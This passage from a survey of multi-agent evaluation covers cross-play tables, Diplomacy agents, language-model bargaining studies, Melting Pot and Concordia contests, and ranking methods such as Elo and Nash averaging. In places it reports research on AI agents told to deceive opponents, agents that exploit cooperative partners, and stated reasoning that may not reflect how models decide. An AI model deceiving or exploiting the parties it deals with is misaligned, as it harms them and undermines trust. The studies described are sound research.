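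One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat below an equal share of 14.3%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Both agents therefore fell below an equal share when the other kind filled the remaining six seats, which can't happen in a two-player game, where at least one side must reach the even mark. Neither result shows which agent is stronger. DORA scored 22.8% among six DipNets, so it can beat weak human-like opponents, though SearchBot scored more than twice as much with them.

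Two DORA runs with different seeds also did badly with each other. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% among six copies of the first. The human-start agent beat SearchBot easily but scored only 3.2% among six DORAs, so its strength among human-like players didn't help it there.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that different training runs probably reach incompatible equilibria. For example, two players may both want to attack a third, but the attack fails unless they agree on which unit moves and which supports it. Overfitting to familiar partners could produce some of the same results. The human-start agent's score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000, which is consistent with agents drifting away from human conventions as they train.

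### Why a constant total is safe only with two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. With three or more players, two of them can share an interest against the rest. For example, we can turn Bach or Stravinsky into a three-player constant-sum game by dividing its payoffs by 5 and giving whatever is left of 1 point to a third player who makes no choices.

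| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both Stravinsky | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Different | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1, but players 1 and 2 still face the same bargaining problem. Player 1 may score low because it plays badly or because its partner follows a different norm.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used the DORA method to train an agent for a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. After a correction for luck, it averaged 78% against five leading human players over 26 games. But the guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium, and this agent was not close to one, since an opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

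Self-play can work in games with more than two players. Bakhtin and colleagues point to six-player poker, where it has produced superhuman agents. Poker players need to coordinate with one another much less than Diplomacy players do.

### Staying close to human play

The successor to DORA kept self-play but tied it to human habits. In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, each player's policy maximizes

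expected reward − λ × (distance from a policy that imitates humans).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. A large λ keeps a player close to human play, and a small λ lets it pursue reward more freely. The agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have a range of λ values but plays with a low λ. It therefore looks for strong moves against opponents it expects to be fairly human-like.

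The researchers tested four agents for 50 games each, always with one agent among six anonymous humans. In all, 62 people took part.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly training kept the simulated players close to human play. BRBot was trained to do as well as possible against a fixed imitation of humans. Diplodocus clearly outperformed DORA, but its lead over BRBot is within the margin of error, so most of the benefit may come from training with human-like partners of any kind. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so self-play alone produced an average player in this group.

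Using human data solves the problem by giving the agent the conventions of the population it will meet, but it doesn't make the agent compatible with everyone. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a language model, fine-tuning it on moves from a search that stays close to a human-like policy. The model outperformed Cicero, an earlier Diplomacy agent from Meta, with 1.5% of Cicero's training data.

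### Language models with different ideas of a fair share

Language models also have habits in how they divide gains, often ones their developers didn't deliberately choose, and two copies of one model share them. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies that couldn't communicate both chose the same option and earned 3 and 2, while the game's randomised equilibrium would have given each 1.2. This self-play score doesn't show what would happen with a different model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which sets such games in high-stakes stories, found that models without communication matched in 47% of Bach-or-Stravinsky cases, slightly below the 50% expected if both players chose at random with equal odds.

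When models can negotiate, their different habits may affect how the gains are split more often than they prevent a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. In self-play, buyers received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, but 98.9% of all the negotiations ended in agreement.

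When a model bargains against itself, the split of the gains can't show whether it is a tough buyer or a soft seller. Matches between different providers' models help separate the two. Qwen's leading model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other providers' models, while Google's kept 48%, so soft selling explains at least part of the 70% that Qwen's model took as a buyer in self-play. Switching the seller to a different provider's model changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

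The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence of cooperation unless the payoffs are also known. The prompts told agents how patient to be, and these instructions explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced, more than the provider did.

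Deals were much rarer in *Sharing the Road* (2026), where one language-model agent bargained for automated vehicles and another for human-driven ones. When both agents had aggressive objectives, they agreed in 35% of trials with unequal traffic and in under 7% with equal traffic, where an even split might seem the obvious answer. Fairness-oriented objectives appeared to make agents more accommodating. When only one agent had such an objective, the result depended on which side it represented, much as in the bargaining Coin Game.

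In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources for several rounds, and the researchers vary the ethical framework given to one of them. Each agent proposes an allocation and justifies it, and the researchers judge how fair the final allocations are. Judging the final allocations treats fairness as a property of the pair, which suits bargaining better than testing each model alone.

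A researcher can't safely label a language model with one norm, although Stastny and colleagues could do this for their tit-for-tat agents. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly chose efficient allocations even when these were very unequal, unlike human respondents. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models almost always accepted allocations in which nobody would prefer another person's share, and almost never accepted looser standards of fairness. The criterion a model used depended on what it was asked to decide. Two copies of the same model could therefore apply different norms if their developers worded the task differently.

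Agents that share a norm can still get poor results. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents had different projects, so an unequal division could have helped both, though these figures alone don't show that equal splitting caused the suboptimal outcomes.

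Language models that compromise readily face the same risk as tit-for-tat agents. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions guided by fairness. Total gains could look similar despite these differences, so totals alone would not reveal them. Binding agreements might offer some protection. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that language-model agents bargained poorly in asymmetric settings, and tested whether contracts the agents write and negotiate themselves can improve the results.

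## Choosing the partners for the test

A cross-play table measures transfer only to the partners in its columns, so the choice of partners can decide the result. Suppose a researcher tests the three invented populations with ten partners, eight of them Restrained, one Greedy and one Reciprocal. Greedy agents average 8.7, Reciprocal agents 7.5 and Restrained agents 7.4. If the pool instead has one Restrained, one Greedy and eight Reciprocal partners, Greedy agents average only 4.5, while the other two averages stay the same. Both pools contain all three kinds of partner. The better pool is the one whose mix is closer to that of the partners the agents will meet in use, but the researcher often doesn't know what that mix will be.

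### The available partners

The easiest partners to obtain are agents trained with the same method from other seeds, followed by agents trained with other algorithms. Results with the two kinds can be far apart: Off-Belief Learning's Hanabi scores were 24.2 with the first and 5.2 with the second. A researcher can also keep a fixed set of partners out of training and use it to test every agent. This makes scores from different laboratories comparable, which they aren't if each laboratory uses whichever agents it happened to train.

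Partners can also be people, or agents built to behave in varied ways. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates six kinds of partner used in games with a shared reward.

| Test partners | Repeatable | Cost | Unlike the training partners | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | High | Yes | Yes |
| Agents that imitate people | Yes | Medium | Yes | No |
| Self-play agents | Yes | Low | No | No |
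| Agents trained to adapt to partners | Yes | Low | No | No |
| Hand-written specialists | Yes | High | Yes | Yes |
| Agents that act at random | Yes | Low | Yes | No |

The answer in the fourth column depends on how the tested agent trained. Self-play agents are marked "no" because many methods use them as training partners. People are the obvious partners for testing an agent that will work with people, but human tests tend to be small. Hu and colleagues tested with 20 players, and Jha and colleagues tested with 80.

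### Melting Pot

A maker of self-driving cars can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use this example to explain why they test agents in both situations. Melting Pot is a collection of games, each with a fixed set of test partners. The first version had 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 test scenarios. The procedure is as follows:

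1. The researcher trains a group of agents, the focal population, on a game's map and rules by any method.
2. In each test scenario, agents from the focal population take some of the seats, and background agents they have never met take the rest.
3. Nobody's weights change during the test. The score is the average return of the focal players alone.

A scenario is in resident mode when focal players are the majority and in visitor mode when they are the minority. In an eight-player game with seven focal players, each focal player has six partners from its own population and one unfamiliar partner, while a lone visitor has seven unfamiliar partners. Resident mode is therefore fairly close to self-play, and it mainly tests whether an established group copes with an outsider. Visitor mode tests whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's habits.

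The designers trained the background agents with special rewards for particular events in the game, then combined the resulting behaviours with short programs. For example, one background agent cleans the river only when other players are cleaning. Focal agents learn only from images and their own reward, so their training may never produce such a partner. *Melting Pot* also has a test in which copies of one policy fill every seat. In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well in self-play but badly in this test, because some of them had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

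*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added roles, so a scenario also specifies which part each player takes. The collection has since grown to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

### Agents trained for the group's reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms. In the ordinary version of each algorithm, each agent learned from its own reward. For all but the zero-sum games, the researchers also trained "prosocial" agents, which learned from the group's average reward. On the whole, the prosocial agents scored lower than the ordinary ones in the test scenarios.

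The self-play scores help explain why prosocial agents did badly with strangers. In grid versions of Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial agents from two of the algorithms did about as well in self-play as the ordinary agents, but with strangers their scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves from defectors. In the chemistry games, the prosocial agents had already done badly in training, so their low test scores were not a failure of transfer. When everyone receives the group's reward, an agent can be rewarded for others' work and never learn to contribute.

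The river-cleaning game was an exception. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance, since selfish ones leave the cleaning to others.

The main score also leaves out how prosocial agents affect their partners. In visitor mode, background players generally earned more beside prosocial agents than beside ordinary ones. Training for the group's reward therefore tended to raise strangers' scores while lowering the agents' own scores with them. In Chicken, the background players' returns rose a great deal but became slightly less equal, probably because not every background player found a prosocial agent to exploit.

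Each combination of algorithm, version and game had only one training run, so the result for any single game could come from an unlucky run. The overall pattern has better support. It also fits the newer language-model results of Piche and colleagues, whose summed-reward agents did well with each other and badly with selfish agents.

### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition built on four of the games. The Prisoner's Dilemma arena had eight players, the river-cleaning game had seven, and the territory-claiming game had nine. In the fourth game, sixteen players planted berries, which grow faster if everyone plants the same colour, although players prefer different colours.

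More than 600 people took part, and 73 teams submitted agents while practising on 22 public scenarios. The organisers kept another 51 scenarios hidden. For ten days, teams could see their scores on 12 of these and adjust their agents. In the final, 23 teams each entered up to three submissions, which the organisers tested on all 51 scenarios. Eight teams beat the best of the earlier Melting Pot agents. Because of the earlier feedback, the final was not entirely new to the teams. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the hidden scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended.

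The winner was a set of hand-written programs, one per game, that used no learning. The programs could distinguish focal players from background players, plan routes and stay out of the line of fire. The organisers had assumed that learned agents wouldn't exploit the difference between the two kinds of player, and had not planned for programmers exploiting it.

That difference mattered because the organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but ranked teams by the focal players' returns alone. Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, and the problem was worst among hand-written agents. In one recorded match, two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only background agent, then divided the territory between themselves. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and very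 badly in others.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results with a statistical model that estimates each submission's cooperative abilities. The model relies on labels for the kinds of cooperation each scenario demands, and on the assumption that an agent is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds the demand. Top submissions were more likely to score well in scenarios labelled as requiring no cooperation, and some lower-ranked submissions appeared to be better cooperators. This fits what the organisers saw in the recordings, but the finding depends on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues want to refine.

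Hiding the partners made it harder to prepare for each one individually, but the score still ignored how those partners did. Their returns were available from the same matches, so including them would have required no extra games.

### Test partners that resemble training partners

A hidden set of partners can still be too easy if they closely resemble the training partners. For example, self-play agents from other seeds are new partners for a Fictitious Co-Play agent, but they may behave much like the self-play agents in its training pool. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests overstate how well an agent will do in use. Cross-play among the methods being compared can also be too easy for a method whose training pool happens to resemble the other methods' agents, but removing the overlapping partners would give different methods different tests.

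ZSC-Eval, their remedy, creates separate test partners in three steps.

One way to generate candidate partners is to train players in pairs. One player learns from the game's ordinary reward plus bonuses or penalties for certain events, such as picking up a plate in a cooking game. Including the ordinary reward discourages sabotage. The other player learns from the ordinary reward alone and so becomes an approximate best response to the first player's habits.

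The method chooses partners whose best responses differ, because two partners can behave differently and still require the same response. It describes each best response by how often various events occur, builds a matrix of the similarities between best responses, and looks for a subset of partners whose similarity matrix has a large determinant, which is larger when the responses are less alike. The method also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

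**Measure.** The score with each partner is

(tested agent's return with the partner) / (best response's return with the same partner).

If the best response earns 60 with a weak partner and 120 with a strong one, an agent that earns 60 with both gets a ratio of 1 with the weak partner and 0.5 with the strong one. The final score averages the middle half of these ratios.

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens by their scores with people, and again by their scores with each of three kinds of artificial partner. The table shows the rank correlation between each artificial-partner ranking and the ranking with people, where 1 means the same order.

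| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first with each type of partner, self-play agents or people, ranked fourth with the other. With only five methods, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The results are encouraging for ZSC-Eval, but they cover only two kitchens.

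One of the five methods, HSP, also trains with partners that have hidden preferences. ZSC-Eval's partners may therefore resemble HSP's training partners, which would inflate HSP's score. Wang and colleagues make the same argument against self-play agents. ZSC-Eval ranked HSP one place higher than people did in Coordination Ring, but the two rankings agreed in Counter Circuit, so any effect was probably small.

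The ratio is harder to interpret in a mixed-motive game, because the best response to a partner may be to exploit it. In the invented table, a Greedy agent paired with a Restrained partner would score 1, the maximum, for stripping the patch, while a Restrained agent would score 0.8 for sharing it.

### Language models that share their weights

"Independently trained" has a fairly clear meaning for small neural networks that start from random weights, but it is less clear for language-model agents. These agents may share much more than a training method, and in many experiments they are the same model with different instructions.

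Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used one model, Kimi-K2, for all the agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each agent wrote a program to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Perhaps deception doesn't help when the code is visible, or perhaps a model can't easily fool a copy of itself. Pairing Kimi-K2 with a different model would help separate these explanations.

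The experiment had ten runs for each pairing, but these were repeated samples from one trained model, Kimi-K2. They show how much Kimi-K2's play varies but not how another model would play. For the error bars discussed earlier, they count as only one training run.

Shared training text causes a further problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that well-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such as tit-for-tat, appear often in the text that models learn from. Two models that cooperate in this game may therefore be recalling the same strategy. Piche and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by calling the two moves A and B and never naming the game. A model that they prompted to reciprocate, without training it to do so, still behaved much like tit-for-tat, but the same prompting approach did not produce robust cooperation in two less familiar games.

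### The Concordia contest

The 2024 successor to the Melting Pot contest used text instead of maps. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Teams wrote only the scaffolding, the code that stores an agent's memories, does calculations and prepares what the model reads.

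The contest had five settings:

- Contestants on a reality show play small social dilemmas and can talk before they choose.
- Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning wages.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

The organisers wrote background characters such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators, and included some uncooperative groups. They tested the agents in 14 held-out scenarios, which covered both resident and visitor modes and varied the time, place and number of players. The best agents then played with one another in a final cross-play round. The paper reports five finalists in some places and six in others.

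The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required it. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the top agents from the baseline. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the participants had fitted their scaffolding to those scenarios.

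Using a single model kept the contest affordable and prevented richer teams from winning with a better one. It also meant that the final round paired Gemma agents with each other. The results compare ways of scaffolding a small 2024 model that sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. They are weak evidence about how the same scaffolding would perform with partners built on other models.

### One starting model, several training runs

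Fine-tuning makes agents somewhat more independent. Piche and colleagues trained eight seeds with Advantage Alignment, which tends to produce reciprocity. But all eight started from the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and training changed only a small set of added weights. This shared start may make it easier for different runs to work together, as with the simulated drivers that began with the same human-like habits.

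Hand-written partners avoid the problem because they share no weights or training text with the learned agents. Piche and colleagues used them in a game about dividing hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. The cooperator lets the other player have whatever that player values more, while the defector always asks for everything. The cells show the focal agent's average reward per round.

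| Focal agent / partner | Cooperator | Defector | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | about 128 | 68.3 | 102.7 |
| Defector | 141.7 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 134.0 | 82.0 | 109.8 |

The figure for two cooperators is the highest average two players can both reach, calculated from the statement that 109.8 is about 86% of that maximum. Cooperators lose heavily to defectors, while Advantage Alignment agents lose almost nothing to them. But Advantage Alignment agents also exploit cooperators, earning 134.0 to the cooperators' 102.7. A test with only defectors and other Advantage Alignment agents as partners would not have shown this.

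The starting model matters too. Ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward led to greedy play in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The evidence for Advantage Alignment comes only from Qwen 2.5. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3 7B broke down and produced malformed text.

### Models from different developers

A table of six models from different companies may contain far fewer than six kinds of partner, even though the models' weights differ. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In one-off games, five of the six defected almost every time and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so there were in effect two kinds of partner. Two of the six entries were also the same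 model, Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that the models behave alike because developers now train them all on reasoning text that earlier models produced.

The models differed more when the researchers changed the rules so that players could gain by cooperating. Players could meet repeatedly, let a mediator whose plan everyone knew decide for them, or agree on payments that depended on what each player did. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with above-average payoffs become more common.

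| Rules | All six models equally common | After the population adapts |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated meetings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Both columns cover the same games and models and differ only in the mixture of partners. The mixture also affects individual models. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common and the second-lowest after the population adapted. Across all four games with contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so Gemini's high score may be partly due to generous partners. Each combination was played only three times, so the averages are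 more reliable than the result of any single pairing.

Scripted partners can add behaviour that none of the models show. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) place language models with copies of themselves, with scripted partners and with another model at the same table. They also work out the best response to each scripted partner, which gives a benchmark that doesn't depend on the other models in the test.

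### Scoring what agents think and say

An agent may cooperate with every partner in a test while waiting for one it can exploit. Its payoffs wouldn't reveal this, but its reasoning might, so *M3-BENCH* scores an agent's stated reasoning and messages as well as its actions and results. The benchmark has 24 mixed-motive games at four levels of difficulty, from one-off choices to games with hidden roles and bluffing. It covers 50 people and eleven models from 2025. Each model played every type of opponent in the pool, with 50 episodes per pairing both with and without messages. The pool also included simple programs that play tit-for-tat, always defect or act at random.

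The table shows scores out of 100 at the hardest level for two general models, two models built for long reasoning, and people.

| Player | Actions and results | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The two reasoning models have the highest reasoning scores and the lowest message scores, a pattern the benchmark's creators call "overthink-undercommunicate". DeepSeek's result is only 2.5 points below the human result, so the two would look similar in a table of outcomes, but a partner that depends on clear messages might work very differently with each.

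These scores combine all opponents, so they don't show which partners a model did well or badly with. The reasoning scores are also based on the explanations models give, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the contestants, assigned the reasoning scores. The main conclusions were the same in tests with a different judge, but a judge from outside the pool would have been better, for the same reason that test partners should come from outside the training pool.

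## Turning the table into a ranking

Researchers often reduce a cross-play table to a ranked list because contests need a winner and a developer may have to pick one agent to release. The three populations in the invented table can be ranked in several ways, and each comes first in at least one ranking.

### Five rankings of the same populations

| Ranked by | Order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won | Greedy (2 wins), then Restrained and Reciprocal (a draw and a loss each) | Which agent earns more than the partner it is playing with? |
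| Mean payoff | Reciprocal 6.33, Restrained 6, Greedy 5.67 | Which earns most if partners come equally from all three populations? |
| Mean payoff without the diagonal | Greedy 7, Reciprocal 5.5, Restrained 5 | Which earns most if it never meets its own kind? |
| Partners' mean payoff | Restrained 8.67, Reciprocal 6.67, Greedy 2.67 | Which is the best company? |
| Mean payoff without the Reciprocal population | Greedy 6.5, Restrained 5 | Which earns most where nobody reciprocates? |

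Greedy wins its matches 10 to 2 and 4 to 3. The second win is a poor result for Greedy's developer, because a Restrained agent would have earned 8 with the same Reciprocal partner. Dropping the diagonal makes sense for a developer who will release a single agent among unfamiliar agents, but not for one who will sell thousands of copies that will play each other.

Ranking by wins and ranking by payoff also give different orders in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980 on total payoff. Yet it never defects first, so it can't outscore its partner in a match. In a later tournament of 176 strategies, described in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), tit-for-tat did not win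 a single match. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for success and the payoff values.

The strategies with the most wins can earn low payoffs. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares 204 strategies. Those with the most wins often got stuck in mutual defection, while those with the highest scores exploited weak strategies but not one another. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found a similar pattern in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, where people played against either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate programs outscored every person they played, but people refused to cooperate fully with them, so they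 earned less than the generous programs.

### Elo ratings

Elo, a rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a single number r. The predicted chance that player i beats player j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore predicts a win rate of 64%. After each game, the rating changes by

K × (result − predicted result),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and K is usually 16 or 32. If two players start level and K is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If the same player wins again, it gains only 14.5, because the formula now gives it a 55% chance.

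Elo counts a win by 10 to 2 the same as a win by 4 to 3, and a draw at 8 each the same as a draw at 3 each. It would put Greedy first and give Restrained and Reciprocal equal ratings, since both lose to Greedy and draw with each other. The ratings would not show that Greedy earns 10 from one of them and only 4 from the other. McKee and colleagues avoided this problem by using Elo only for Capture the Flag, where winning is the objective.

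Elo can also mislead in purely competitive games. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* shows that the ratings settle when each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so very different tables can produce the same ratings. Suppose each pair plays five games, and C wins three against A and three against B, while A wins four against B. A and C have six wins each and get the same rating, although C wins most of its games against both A and B.

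In a real example, two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen, formed a cycle. The first AlphaGo version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Copies of an agent can distort the ratings too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three players predict that A will beat C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction drops to about 63%, although A and C play as before. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares several ranking methods, and adding eight near-copies to its pool of eight agents generally increased ranking errors.

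Despite these faults, Elo often predicts results well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that it frequently beats more complex models when each player has played few games, because a simple model needs less data. More complex models do better when each player has played many games. A cross-play table usually has many games for every pairing, so there is less reason to compress it into Elo ratings.

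### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* introduced Nash averaging in 2018 to stop duplicate agents from distorting a ranking. It works as follows:

1. Convert each win rate into its logit, or log-odds, which is 0 for an even match.
2. Treat the resulting table as a game in which two players each choose an agent, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent wins.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game, which may be a random mixture of agents. If there are several, take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread mixture.
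4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, which is 4.6 in log-odds. The equilibrium gives each agent a third of the weight, and all three get a rating of 0. If someone enters a second copy of C, the simple averages change to −1.15 for A, +1.15 for B and 0 for both copies of C, so B seems best. At the new equilibrium, A and B keep a third each and the two copies of C share the remaining third. Every agent faces the same mixture of behaviour as before, so all the ratings remain 0.

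When several equilibria exist, adding a copy of an agent can still change the ratings, although the paper presents this invariance as general. Suppose that A and B draw with each other, while D loses to A by 1 in log-odds and to B by 3. The maximum-entropy mixture is half A and half B, which gives D a rating of −2. Adding a copy of A reduces B's share to one third and raises D's rating to −1.67. In a two-player zero-sum game, a copy can't change which agents share the top rating.

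The ratings can also jump after a tiny change in the data. Suppose the first agent beats the second 82% of the time, the second beats the third 82% of the time, and the first and third are almost exactly even. If the third wins slightly more than half of its games against the first, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If the first wins slightly more than half, the first gets all the weight and the second agent's rating falls to −1.5. With a handful of training runs, a researcher often couldn't tell which case holds.

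### Why several equilibria are a problem

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026), which studies how different algorithms choose among equilibria, points out that this choice can't change the value of a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. In such a game, playing an equilibrium mixture also guarantees at least that expected payoff against any opponent.

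Neither guarantee holds in a mixed-motive game. The invented table has several equilibria, and rating each population by its payoff against an equilibrium partner gives different results depending on the equilibrium.

| Equilibrium partner | Restrained | Greedy | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Greedy | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Always Reciprocal | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Restrained or Reciprocal, with equal odds | 8 | 7 | 8 |

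Greedy ties for first place when its partner is Greedy and comes last with either of the other two. The equilibrium in the last row has the maximum entropy of all those in which both players use the same mixture. Choosing it would settle which equilibrium to use, but the ratings could then change when someone enters a copy of an existing agent. With a second copy of Restrained, the maximum-entropy equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each copy and a third on Reciprocal. Greedy's rating then rises from 7 to 8, and it shares first place.

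*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) bases its ratings on correlated equilibria. In this setup, a hypothetical device draws a combination of strategies at random and privately tells each player which one to use. The draws form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. These equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and they allow players to coordinate. The method rates a strategy by its average payoff when the device recommends it. The method still requires choosing one equilibrium, and the paper recommends a maximum-entropy choice, which distributes weight differently when copies of a strategy are added.

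### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing an equilibrium by rating each strategy with a quantity that comes out the same for every equilibrium that could be chosen. That quantity is the deviation gain, or how much a player would gain by ignoring the device and always using one strategy. The method has four steps:

1. For any possible device, calculate the deviation gain of every strategy.
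2. Find a device that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible.
3. Give that value as a rating to the strategies that can't go any lower, and fix it.
4. Repeat for the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

Each round is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The ratings are never above 0, because a device with no positive gains always exists. A player who always used a strategy with a rating close to 0 would lose little by doing so.

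In the invented game, the best device tells one player to enter Greedy and the other Restrained 80% of the time, with each player equally likely to get Greedy. The other 20% of the time, it tells both to enter Reciprocal. A player who follows it earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 on average.

| Player's choice | Average payoff | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the device | 6.4 | – |
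| Always Greedy | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| Always Reciprocal | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| Always Restrained | 5.6 | −0.8 |

Greedy and Reciprocal therefore share first place. Adding a copy of any population, or a mixture of existing ones, would not change these ratings. But adding two copies of Restrained would change the ranking by mean payoff, moving Greedy from last to first with 7.4, ahead of Reciprocal with 7.0 and Restrained with 6.8.

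A developer has little obvious reason to care about this device, though. It has players take turns exploiting each other, which no agent in the table arranged to do. Two Reciprocal agents earn 8 each, but either developer could switch to Restrained at no loss, so the largest deviation gain there is 0. The method selects the device that yields 6.4 because deviating from it lowers a player's payoff. Marris and colleagues argue that such strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs, but in this game the strictest one yields less.

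Deviation ratings also don't measure how an agent affects its partners. They leave out the column effects from the additive split, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting is rated 0 and cooperating −1, no matter how much defecting lowers the partner's payoff.

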